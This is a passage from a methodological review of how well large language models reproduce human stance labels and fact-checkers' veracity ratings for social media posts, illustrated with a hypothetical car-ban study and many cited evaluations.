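6. The model passes if it beats at least half of the coders.

The allowance, $\varepsilon$, can determine whether the model passes. Suppose that, on 100 posts, the model is closer to the other coders on eight, Ana is closer on 12, and they tie on 80. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.88 and $\rho^h$ is 0.92. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.15, the model passes against Ana (p ≈ 0.008), even though she was closer more often. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, it does not (p ≈ 0.09). Passing means that the model is not much worse than a human. Before seeing the results, the team should decide how much worse it will accept.

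A model can also pass while agreeing only moderately with the humans. In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a study of the inner workings of language models, a model beat all three human annotators on one task, though its average kappa was 0.44. The sample had 29 items, well below the recommended 50.

Trying more prompts makes it more likely that at least one will pass the test. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applies the test to grading student answers on 103 criteria. For 90 of the criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed, but only 42% of all 5,787 combinations did. With about 56 attempts per criterion, some of the passes may be luck. A team that compares prompts should use one set of posts to choose a prompt and another to run the test.

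The test works poorly when each person labels only a few items, as crowd workers often do. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated ten pairs, too few to tell whether the model had outperformed any one of them. Omar and colleagues designed their newer test for such data. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each post, replaces one with the model's, and compares alpha before and after. The model passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. About 100 items are often enough for this test.

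One study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step prompting, the models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on hate speech. Every model also failed on a dataset called Loneliness, even though the human coders agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.90.

In simulations, even a model that labelled at random could pass the test when human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using it only when alpha is at least 0.2. No test based on human labels can detect an error that the humans share. For example, if the coders and the model all take "can't wait" in the Norwell post literally, the model will pass.

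### Posts on which the coders disagree

Many researchers deal with disagreement by dropping the posts that caused it, as Mohammad and colleagues did, and this makes the model's test easier.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the researchers held out one of their three coders at a time and split the texts by whether the other two agreed. On the seven tasks with higher human reliability, the 13 models matched the held-out coder on 89% of texts where the other two agreed, but only 66% where they disagreed. Each task had two labels, so random guessing would have matched the held-out coder about 50% of the time.

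Suppose the car-ban coders agree on 150 of 200 posts. At those rates, the model would match another coder on 83% of all 200, but the team would report 89% if it dropped the 50 disputed posts. The model still has to label every post in the full collection, including sarcastic ones and complaints about the start date. The team would do better to keep the disputed posts, settle their labels through discussion or an additional coder, and report the model's score on them separately.

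The models also disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts that divided the humans. Overall, they agreed more with the humans on tasks where the humans agreed more with one another. On the seven more reliable tasks, human alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with the humans. On the other seven, human alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the coders less than the models did.

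The researchers conclude from this that attentive humans and recent models are "observationally equivalent", and that a human label should not automatically prevail when the two differ. There is good evidence that unclear texts and codebooks cause much of the disagreement, but the claim of equivalence is harder to accept. A model at 0.47 is some way short of the human benchmark of 0.61, which is itself low because the three researchers did the coding themselves, without training or discussion. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. Average agreement also doesn't show the direction of the errors. A model could match the human average and still label posts by members of the Motorists' Party *against* too often.

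Their practical advice applies whether or not models are equivalent to human coders. They recommend that a team have several people apply the codebook to a small random sample, then run several models on further texts and have human reviewers check those on which the models disagree. The team should revise the codebook until revision stops helping, and discard any model that agrees with the humans much less than the humans agree with each other.

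Some posts will remain open to more than one reading, so the researchers propose reporting a range. Suppose the model labels 16 of 200 posts *against*, and reviewers find 15 posts that could reasonably go either way, including five of those 16. If none of the 15 is really *against*, the total is 11 posts, or 5.5%. If all of them are, it is 26, or 13%. The simple version of this range assumes that the other 185 labels are correct, which would be a poor assumption for the model in the team's table.

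In a large collection, disagreement between models can replace the reviewers' judgement of which posts are unclear, as long as people also check a random sample to correct it. The random sample is essential. If every model reads "can't wait" literally, the models will not disagree about the Norwell post, and a person will notice the problem only if that post is in the sample.

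## How closely stance labels match human labels

The case for using LLMs to label stance began with the 2023 study of ChatGPT that also compared temperatures. Gilardi and colleagues compared ChatGPT's labels for 6,183 tweets and news articles with those of crowd workers and trained political science students, all using the same codebooks. In the stance task, annotators decided whether a tweet's author wanted to repeal Section 230, wanted to keep it, or was neutral. Section 230 is the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Measured against the students' labels, ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

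That average includes other tasks, such as sorting texts by topic, so it does not measure stance labeling alone. Gilardi and colleagues tested stance labeling only on tweets about content moderation, because tweets from members of Congress covered too many subjects and an attempt to label news articles for stance had failed. They also scored ChatGPT only on texts where two students had chosen the same label, which left out the hardest ones. Even so, ChatGPT was more accurate without worked examples than crowd workers, the usual source of cheap labels. The accuracy scores could not show whether it matched trained coders, because the students' labels were the standard.

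### A test on long political posts

*Large Language Models Unpack Complex Political Opinions through Target-Stance Extraction* (Togay, Kunneman and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on posts from r/NeutralPolitics, a Reddit forum whose rules require civility and sources. The posts averaged 106 words, compared with 17 for tweets in a widely used 2016 stance dataset. The task was also harder than the car-ban team's because the annotator had to identify both the stance and its target, chosen from a list of 138 that included politicians, parties and policies.

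Three research assistants trained for three weeks and then labelled 1,084 posts, with two of them labelling each post. Both coders chose the same target for 568 posts and gave the same stance on 385 of those (68%). Of the 183 disagreements about stance, 149 were between *neutral* and another label, and 34 were between *positive* and *negative*. An expert then checked a balanced test set of 200 posts drawn from those on which both coders agreed, with 50 for each stance and 50 that had no target.

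Togay and colleagues ran every model at temperature zero except o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that does not support that setting, and found that results varied little over three runs. They tried the instructions alone and then with each of four additions: one worked example per stance, neighbouring posts from the same thread, the codebook's descriptions of the targets, and the examples and descriptions together. These are the stance F1 scores for five of the models.

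| Model | Instructions only | Examples | Thread | Descriptions | Examples and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

o3's best score is based on about 150 posts, so its margin of error is roughly five points either way, and most of the differences among the top four models could be due to chance. Llama 4 Maverick's score changed by more than that margin. Descriptions of the targets raised it by 18 points, and adding examples to those descriptions removed most of that gain.

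The 0.87 for o3 is slightly inflated. On the 119 posts where o3 picked the same target as the coders, it matched their stance on about 100, or 84%. The 0.87 appears to include another 30 posts that both o3 and the coders marked as having no target, and so had no stance to label.

Like the coders, o3 had the most trouble with *neutral* posts. It found 93% of the positive posts and 88% of the negative ones, but only 69% of the neutral ones, because it tended to treat weak cues as a stance. For example, one post asked why the Democratic Party did not treat campaign finance reform as a major issue. The coders took this as a neutral question, but o3 labelled it *negative*.

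All of these scores come from posts on which the coders had agreed. Togay and colleagues also tested o3 on 20 posts that the coders had disagreed about. It matched the expert's label on 12, gave a reasonable alternative on 3 and was wrong on 5. With only 20 posts, the true match rate could be anywhere between about 40% and 80%, although Togay and colleagues describe the best models as robust on such posts.

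### Stances that the reader has to infer

Some posts state a stance outright ("Ban petrol cars now"), but in others the reader has to infer it. To count the plumbers post as opposition, a reader has to assume that plumbers need their vans, that the vans run on petrol and that the author minds, none of which the post states. Two careful coders may make different assumptions, and the model has no information about which ones they made.

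Li and Conrad (2024), in *Advancing Annotation of Stance in Social Media Posts*, tested this on 1,000 tweets from 2020 about a plan, blocked by the Supreme Court, to add a citizenship question to the US census. Ten crowd workers rated each tweet on two sliders from −50 to 50, one for how far the author favoured the question and the other for how likely it was that the author believed the census would include it. Li and Conrad averaged the ten ratings on each slider and converted the averages into labels, counting anything between −17 and 17 as *neutral* or *can't tell*.

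People who tweet about a policy often give their opinion but seldom mention what they know about its legal status. One person wrote about colleagues at the Census Bureau "trying to count our citizens", and the judges inferred that they did not know about the ruling. On a test set of 200 tweets, the models did much better at labeling opinion than knowledge. The table gives the F1 score for each label.

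| Model and prompt | Favours | Opposes | Knew of ruling | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, instructions only | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, two examples | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 70B, instructions only | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B, two examples | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.37 |

The score of zero means GPT-4, without examples, did not correctly identify any author who was unaware of the ruling. Opposition was also harder to detect than support. The judges' ratings varied more for opponents, which Li and Conrad take as a sign that opponents expressed themselves less directly.

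They then used the spread of the ten ratings to predict whether a model would match the human label. A ten-point rise in the standard deviation of the opinion ratings was associated with a fall of about a third in the odds of a match. For the knowledge ratings, the fall was more than 40%. The pattern is clear, but it explains only a small part of why models matched the humans on some tweets and not others. It also arises partly from averaging the ratings. When the ten judges disagree, their mean moves towards the middle of the scale, where a tweet that averages 16 is *neutral* and one that averages 18 is *favour*. A model can easily choose a different label from the humans there without having misread the tweet.

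GPT-4 and Llama 3 are old models now, and progress has been fast. Llama 2 70B, the predecessor of Llama 3 70B, scored only 0.39 and 0.36 on the two opinion labels without examples. But newer models still disagree with each other on hedged text. *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro could tell if researchers treated certain statistical models as descriptions of how the brain works or only as useful tools. Few researchers say which directly. The three models agreed well on 5,911 quotations in the two most common categories (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78), but alpha was only 0.16 on 859 quotations in the hedged middle of the scale.

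Alpha tends to fall when researchers analyze only a narrow part of a scale, so the contrast exaggerates the difference. Kucuk and colleagues suspect that human coders would have disagreed on the same passages, but they could not check because a single expert supplied their reference labels.

### Posts that mention two targets

A post can be hostile to one target and favourable to another, as in "The mayor is a disgrace, but she's right about the cars." A program that measures only tone cannot separate the two stances. *Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025), a RAND Corporation study, tested whether LLMs do better.

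One study used 626 tweets by ordinary users from around the 2020 US presidential election. Of these, 250 mentioned only Joe Biden, 250 only Donald Trump and 126 both. Two people scored each tweet's stance towards each candidate it mentioned, from −1 to 1, with a reliability of 0.85. Scores from GPT-4o at temperature zero correlated at 0.783 with the average of the two coders' scores. GPT-4o still outperformed the other methods when a tweet mentioned both candidates. On those tweets, VADER, a program that adds up the emotional values of words, had a correlation of −0.1 for Biden, which is no better than guessing.

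The GPT models did relatively poorly when Griswold and colleagues' prompt asked for the general sentiment of a tweet instead of naming the target, especially on tweets that mentioned both men.

A correlation of 0.783 is encouraging, but it does not show whether GPT-4o's scores are consistently too high or too low. Correlation measures whether the model puts posts in the right order. If GPT-4o had scored every tweet 0.3 too low, the correlation would be the same, but many neutral tweets would have become negative. A team that wants to count opponents, such as the car-ban team, needs the full table of human labels against model labels.

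### Where models fall short of trained coders

The closest real counterpart to the car-ban project is *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026), a study of American arguments about data centres that labelled some 800 Reddit posts as *favor*, *against* or *neutral*. Two annotators with engineering backgrounds worked out the labelling rules together, then each labelled 300 posts. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.786. DeepSeek v3.1, the best of four models, had an average kappa of 0.656 with the two annotators. Koyama and colleagues describe this as 83% of the human ceiling, which is the ratio of the two kappas, not 83% accuracy.

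The model was least precise on *favor*, the rarest label, which it assigned to 96 posts. When Koyama and colleagues read these to find out why people supported data centres, they kept only 12 and dropped the rest because the posts fitted no theme or the model had mislabelled them. They do not say how many were mislabelled. If half were, opposing posts outnumbered supporting ones by about five to one, rather than the 2.6 to one the study reports.

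Even a good model can be wrong about most of the posts it gives a rare label. Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of the posts supporting the car ban *for*, and wrongly labels 5% of all other posts *for*. In a balanced test set with 50 posts for each of three stances, it labels 45 supporting posts and five others *for*, so 90% of its *for* labels are right. In a collection of 1,000 posts with only 50 supporting the ban, it labels 45 supporting posts and about 48 others *for*, so fewer than half of its *for* labels are right. A good score on a balanced set, such as the one Togay and colleagues used, is therefore weak evidence that a model's labels for a rare stance will be reliable in the full collection.

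The rules in the data-centre study count a post as *against* if it reports news of a rejected data centre, whatever the poster thinks. Humans and models can apply such a rule consistently, but the labels then measure what kind of material people share, and readers may mistake them for a measure of public opinion.

Models have also trailed human coders on news. For *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), two people labelled the stance of 150 sentences about the war in Ukraine and agreed with a kappa of 0.77. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had a kappa of 0.62 with one of them and 0.58 with the other.

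These results seem to conflict with those of Goyal and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o did at least as well as a single human coder. Part of the explanation may be that a model can match people who have only read the codebook and still fall short of people who wrote it. The two engineers had settled their rules by discussing real posts, while the model received only the written version. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, where most recent models came close to human agreement, the coders had deliberately avoided such discussion.

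Most errors confuse *neutral* with another stance, but models err in different directions. While o3 labelled neutral posts as taking a stance, *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of three models, found that every model tested on stance shifted strong political judgements towards neutral. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to label Reddit comments on the war in Gaza and found that the model slightly overused the label *undefined*. The model still matched the human label on 83.6% of 1,057 test comments with a basic prompt and 87.0% with a more carefully designed one.

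A model that softens stances will make the public look less divided over the car ban than it is, and one that overreads weak cues will make it look more divided. The team can tell which kind of model it has by comparing the model's labels with the human labels and counting how many posts move into *neutral* and how many move out of it.

### Guessing the author's party is a different task

An often-quoted accuracy figure of 93% comes from a task similar to stance labelling, but not the same. In *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, Törnberg (2024) gave GPT-4 single tweets by American politicians and asked whether the author was a Democrat or a Republican. GPT-4 was right on 93.4% of 500 tweets. Three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields averaged 83% individually and reached 86% by majority vote. Crowd workers averaged 80%.

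Human labels are the standard for judging stance, so a model cannot prove more accurate than every human coder. It can when the task is to identify a politician's party, because party is a public fact.

A politician's party can also be identifiable from a tweet that takes no stance. One politician tweeted support for Down Syndrome Awareness Month, which nobody could label as *for* or *against* anything in dispute. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed that the politician was a Democrat, while GPT-4 correctly guessed Republican.

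Among politicians, party and stance nearly coincide on some subjects. When Griswold and colleagues hand-coded 200 tweets by members of Congress about Biden and Trump, party correlated with stance at 0.87. Party probably predicts stance less well among ordinary people. A model that labels posts about the car ban by guessing the author's party will be right about most members of the Motorists' Party but wrong about those who support the ban.

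Törnberg's study also provides some of the better evidence on languages other than English. He repeated the test in 11 countries, mostly with tweets in the local language but always with the prompt in English. Accuracy was highest in the United States and lowest in Sweden, where politicians mostly tweet about personal matters. Accuracy was higher for Turkey and Poland than for the United Kingdom, so language cannot have been the main obstacle.

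*Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026) used GPT-5 to label tweets in English, Spanish, Japanese and Turkish as optimistic or pessimistic about prices. On a sample of 2,700, the model's agreement with the majority of three human annotators was 0.80, while agreement between pairs of annotators was 0.67 to 0.71. Comparing the model with a majority vote, but annotators with each other, favours the model. The labels also had no neutral option, which removes the hardest part of stance labelling. Neither study shows how well a model would label stance towards a local car ban in Turkish or Polish.

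### Models trained for the task

Before LLMs, researchers usually trained a smaller model on several hundred or several thousand hand-labelled examples. They can also train an LLM further (fine-tune it) on such examples. The evidence is mixed on whether training on hand-labelled examples is still worth the effort.

On Törnberg's task, GPT-4 easily beat BERT, an older kind of language model, which scored 81% after training on 10,000 tweets. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for Reddit comments that respond to misinformation, where models trained for the task did better than LLMs given only instructions. Griswold and colleagues got their best results by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 250 hand-scored tweets per candidate, although putting four examples in the prompt worked almost as well. But on tweets about HPV vaccination, prompting with examples beat fine-tuning. More examples did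 not always help, and examples that covered every stance often worked better than randomly chosen ones, especially with smaller models.

Törnberg gives a reason to be careful with such comparisons. A model trained on one group's labels learns that group's habits, including its mistakes, and scores higher for repeating them when it is tested against the same group's labels. This is no disadvantage for a team that only wants to extend its own coders' judgements to more posts, but it means that a higher score need not reflect a better reading of the posts.

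### Could the models have seen the answers?

Large language models are trained on much of the public internet, where many stance datasets are freely available. If a model's training data included the test tweets and their labels, it might recall the answers and do worse on new posts. Aiyappa and colleagues raised this objection to early evaluations of ChatGPT in 2023, and Li and Conrad repeat it. Griswold and colleagues add that test data could also enter training if a company trains later versions of a model on what users typed into earlier ones. The providers that Togay and colleagues used state that they do not train on text submitted through their APIs.

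An obvious way to check for memorisation is to test the model on posts it cannot have seen. Gilardi and colleagues added tweets from January 2023 for this purpose. ChatGPT's accuracy at deciding whether a tweet was about content moderation was 70% on tweets from 2020 and 2021 but 59% on the new ones. Memorisation could explain the drop, but Gilardi and colleagues attribute it to the prompt, which had no examples of tweets about the suspension of particular users, a type common in the new sample. Their explanation is plausible, but this comparison cannot distinguish it from memorisation, because the new tweets differed in subject as well as date.

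New labels on old posts can guard against memorisation even if the model has seen the posts. Li and Conrad's tweets dated from 2020 and could have been in the training data, but crowd workers did not rate them until 2022, for that study. The results also do not look like recall, because GPT-4 did far worse on what the tweeters knew than on what they thought, and a model that had memorised the ratings should have done about equally well on both.

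Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain most of the agreement in these studies, though it may well inflate scores on the older public datasets. A dataset also becomes less useful as a test once its makers publish it, as Togay and colleagues plan to do with theirs. The car-ban team can avoid the problem by labelling its own sample and keeping those labels offline until the model has finished labelling.

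### When stance labels match well

Some categories are much easier for people to agree on than others. The coders in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reached an alpha of 0.87 on whether a text was negative campaigning, and −0.02 on whether it used emotive rhetoric. Opposition to a named policy is much closer to negative campaigning, but individual posts still differ a good deal. For the car ban, the evidence suggests something like this:

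| Post | Expected match | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Ban petrol cars from the centre. It's overdue." | Good | The author names the target and states the stance. |
| "The mayor is a disgrace, but she's right about the cars." | Fairly good | Large models can separate two targets if the prompt names the one that matters. |
| "Council votes 7–4 for car ban" (with a link) | Depends on the codebook | Without a rule for shared news, coders and models will each make up their own. |
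| "Petrol cars out of the centre by March. Has anyone told the plumbers?" | Poor | The reader has to infer the stance, and *neutral* is a reasonable answer. |
| "Norwell says hello" | Poor | The stance depends on an argument that the model may know nothing about. |

The effect of sarcasm on model labels is less clear, because Griswold and colleagues did not test it separately. People also have trouble with sarcasm. The two human annotators in *Long Live Fine-Tuning* rarely confused comments that accepted a false claim with comments that corrected it, and when they did, the comment was usually sarcastic or ironic.

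Published tests also lag behind current models. Two of the studies above, from November 2026, used GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek v3.1, both more than a year old by then. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes on sarcasm and on posts with two targets, but it would not do much better on the plumbers post unless the team added a rule to the codebook.

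## How closely veracity labels match fact-checkers

The Norwell post's veracity, unlike its stance, depends on facts outside the post. A model can reach the label *false* in any of three ways.

The model may have learned the facts in training, from the register's figures or an article that checked the claim. It may retrieve evidence through a search tool or from documents that the team puts in the prompt. Or it may rely on surface features, such as the sarcasm, the round figure of "a third" and the line about the Motorists' Party, if posts with such features were often false in its training data.

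All three routes lead to the right label here, so a score for agreement with fact-checkers doesn't show which one the model used. On other posts, the routes can give different labels. Memory fails on a claim about last week's closures, and retrieval fails if the search tool finds only other posts that repeat the claim. Surface signs fail when a member of the Motorists' Party quotes the register correctly. That last failure would matter most if the team wanted to compare how often each side passes on false claims, because the labels would already depend partly on which side the poster was on.

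A model can also reach the same verdict as a fact-checker through quite different reasoning. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compared models' reasoning about scientific claims with that of human fact-checkers. Only 19% of GPT-5's reasoning and 12% of Claude Opus 4.7's aligned with the fact-checkers'. Another 63% of GPT-5's and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's differed from the fact-checkers' but was still relevant to the claim and sufficient to decide it.

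### Fifteen models and six ratings

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek could reproduce PolitiFact's ratings. The claims came from PolitiFact's archive for 2007 to October 2024. Each model received a claim and the speaker's name, and chose one of the six ratings or "not enough information". The name was included as an aid, so models could have relied on it instead of assessing the claim's content.

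DeVerna and colleagues report using a temperature of zero in every test. The setting may not have taken effect in OpenAI's reasoning models, since o3, a model in the same family, does not support it.

The models labeled claims under four conditions: the claim alone, with web search, with summaries of PolitiFact articles, and with both. These are the macro F1 scores for six of the models on 6,137 claims. Prompts that included summaries had six each.

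| Model | Claim only | Web search | Summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

Models score very low when given only the claim. GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's rating for 27% of the claims, while a program that rated everything "false" would have matched 31%. That program's macro F1 would be only 0.08, though, because it would never find the other five ratings. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, rated roughly 70% of the claims "mostly false", which suggests that it defaulted to that label rather than assessing each claim. Reasoning models scored only 0.06 higher than standard ones on average. Caution may explain some of the shortfall, since an answer of "not enough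 information" could never match a rating.

Web search greatly improved the scores of OpenAI's models but didn't improve those of Google's. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a web address in only 14 of its answers, so it may hardly have used what it found. GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers and GPT-4o mini in 44%, which means their scores depend partly on finding an already published verdict. Finding the verdict wasn't enough on its own, though, because GPT-4o mini still scored 0.19 lower than GPT-4o.

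Nearly 99% of the sources that OpenAI's models chose are generally credible by the ratings of NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The sources also leaned left, even with PolitiFact excluded. DeVerna and colleagues leave open whether the models, the search tools or the supply of reliable sources caused this.

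### Summaries that contain the verdict

To produce the highest scores, DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise about 24,000 PolitiFact articles. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. A program then fetched the summaries most similar to each claim, and the right one was among the top six 98% of the time.

A model in this condition had to recognise which summary matched the claim and copy its rating. A program that did this perfectly would have been right on about 98% of claims, while GPT-4o was right on 86%. The ratings GPT-4o chose almost always matched PolitiFact's, so it probably answered "not enough information" on most of the claims it missed. Llama 3.2 3B reached only 0.38, even though its input usually included the answer.

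DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. Their experiment can't establish this, because no condition gave the models PolitiFact's evidence without its verdict. The result is still useful to a platform, because old false claims keep coming back and someone has often already checked them. It is of very little use to the car-ban team, because no fact-checker has looked into Norwell's shops.

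*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) comes closer to the missing test. In its experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the same claims three times with the same prompt: from the claim alone, with documents that a simple word-matching program retrieved, and with the "gold" evidence supplied with the dataset.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
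| Claim only | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved by word matching | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Gold evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

With good evidence, the model labelled four more claims correctly on AVeriTeC, a collection of real fact-checked claims, and one more on ClimateCheck than it did without documents. With poor evidence, it labelled 27 fewer correctly on AVeriTeC. The researchers call retrieval the bottleneck, which seems right for a system that must retrieve its evidence. But the model did well without any documents, and AVeriTeC has been public since 2023, so the model may have memorized some of the claims or even their verdicts. A team that adds documents to its prompts should also score the model without them to check whether the documents make the labels worse.

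### Two labels or six

Claude Opus 4.8's 81% and GPT-4o's 27% are not directly comparable, because Opus 4.8 is a newer model and was tested on different claims with different labels. The number of labels alone can change a score greatly. DeVerna and colleagues report that in 2023, Hoes and colleagues found GPT-3 was right on nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when they merged the ratings into true and false. On the six-point scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% for claims rated "true" to 47% for those rated "mostly true". A year later, Quelle and Bovet gave models a Google search tool, and accuracy still ranged from 0% to 86% depending on the rating.

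Suppose a model rates 100 claims on a six-point scale, matching the fact-checkers' rating on 40 and missing it by one step on the other 60. The scale has five boundaries between neighbouring ratings, and merging the ratings into two labels keeps only one of those boundaries. If the misses are spread evenly across the five, only 12 cross the remaining boundary and still count as errors. Accuracy for the same answers rises from 40% to 88%.

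Merging the ratings also makes guessing easier. PolitiFact had rated 60% of DeVerna and colleagues' 6,137 claims "mostly false" or worse, so a program that called everything false would be right 60% of the time. Counting "half true" as false too would raise that to 75%. On a similar mix of claims, the 70% from 2023 would be ten points above the program's score or five points below it, depending on how "half true" was counted.

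### Models that doubt too much

The models in DeVerna and colleagues' study date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (October 2026) tests newer ones, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model received 800 claims, first with details of the person who posted them and then without those details.

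Without the details, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 mini to 0.79 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true claims that the model labels true and the share of false claims that it labels false, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers ran the newer models with reasoning switched off or at low effort, and these models would probably do better with more reasoning and a search tool.

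The two lowest scorers, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled 68% to 70% of the true claims as false. Their balanced accuracy implies they labelled about 94% of the false claims correctly. The overall accuracy of such a model can be high or low depending on what share of the claims are true.

Wack and Warren calculated that 39 fact-checking organisations had rated only 8% of the claims they checked true. The organisations choose which claims to check, but Wack and Warren could not establish which of their criteria keep the share so low. Among posts that X users chose to ask Grok about and that received a clear verdict, Grok judged 51% true. A model that labels 31% of true claims and 94% of false ones correctly would be right 89% of the time on the fact-checkers' mix and about 62% of the time on an even mix. The car-ban team should therefore take its test posts from its own collection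 rather than from a fact-checker's archive.

*From Leniency to Suspicion* also directly tests one surface sign, the poster's fact-check history. The researchers told the models either that a poster had no such history or that fact-checkers had rated two of the poster's earlier posts false. The one-word verdicts of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed. When the researchers asked for a rating instead, the history shifted every model's answers, so a cue can evidently influence a model without being strong enough to change its label.

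### Claims that nobody has checked yet

A model's training data is little help in checking a claim about this week's news, and retrieval depends on whether anyone has published reliable evidence. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and found 39 major errors in the first five months of its trial. Most of the models it asked mistook an AI-generated image of a Ryanair cabin window for a real one. Some chatbots gave the right answer days later, but they often cited Full Fact's own articles, in which case their agreement with fact-checkers was not independent.

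A model that can search can answer many questions about same-day news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February 2026 test of six commercial chatbots on 2,100 questions about that day's news, in six regions and languages. Many of the chatbots got over 90% of the multiple-choice questions right, but they did much worse when a question's premise was slightly wrong. This weakness matters more for veracity labels than the high scores do, because a false post is very often a true story with one detail changed.

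NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots repeated false news claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. NewsGuard tested only ten claims, all false, so the figure doesn't measure how often the chatbots wrongly reject true claims.

Current models also disagree with one another about real claims. Lenz Research, a fact-checking company, gave 1,000 user-submitted claims to five systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro with and without search. According to Particle.news' *Study Finds Top AI Models Disagree on Two‑Thirds of Real‑World Fact Checks*, at least one system differed from the others on 672 claims, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.64. The first figure suggests more disagreement than the second because it counts a claim even if only one system differed. But on 343 claims, two systems were at least two steps apart on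 a four-step scale, which is hard to attribute to shades of meaning.

### Grok, Perplexity and hired fact-checkers

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied about 1.67 million requests from 2025 in which X users asked Grok or Perplexity's bot to check a post. Professional fact-checkers rated 100 of the posts. Grok agreed with them on 54.5% and Perplexity on 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 64.0%. Versions of Grok accessed through its API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and not significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

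The latest version of the paper, from September 2026, is retitled *Fact-checking using AI* and adds Lin and Pennycook as authors. Three hired fact-checkers rated its 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Wack and Warren cite it as finding that Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and that the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

The gap has shrunk from 9.5 points to 1.4, and more than half of the change comes from lower agreement among the humans. A 1.4-point difference on 188 posts is well within sampling error, so these figures give no good reason to think that Grok-3 was worse than a single fact-checker. They also don't show that its verdicts were reliable. If the three ratings were equally common, two people choosing at random would agree on a third of the posts, and 59.3% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only 0.39.

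The two papers also seem to disagree about how closely Grok and Perplexity match each other. In the early version of their paper, Renault and colleagues found that the two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts both had rated and gave opposite verdicts on 13.6%. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge posts that Grok had already rated, and it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's *true* verdicts and 79.8% of its *false* ones.

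Most of this difference comes from the middle category. Wack and Warren sampled 200 *true*, 200 *false* and 200 *mixed* verdicts from Grok. Their two percentages exclude Grok's *mixed* verdicts and the posts that Perplexity rated mixed or could not resolve. If mixed and unresolved count as a single middle category, the two models agreed on 324 of the 600 posts (54%) and gave opposite verdicts on 64 (11%), which is close to what Renault and colleagues found. *Mixed* verdicts are less common on X than in this sample, and weighting the results to match Grok's usual distribution of verdicts raises agreement to about 61%.

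The instructions probably account for some of the remaining agreement. Wack and Warren told Perplexity to judge only a post's central claim and to ignore loose wording and rounded figures, which removes several reasons for two checkers to differ. They acknowledge that agreement between two models overstates accuracy when both make the same mistake.

### Labels for how a post reads

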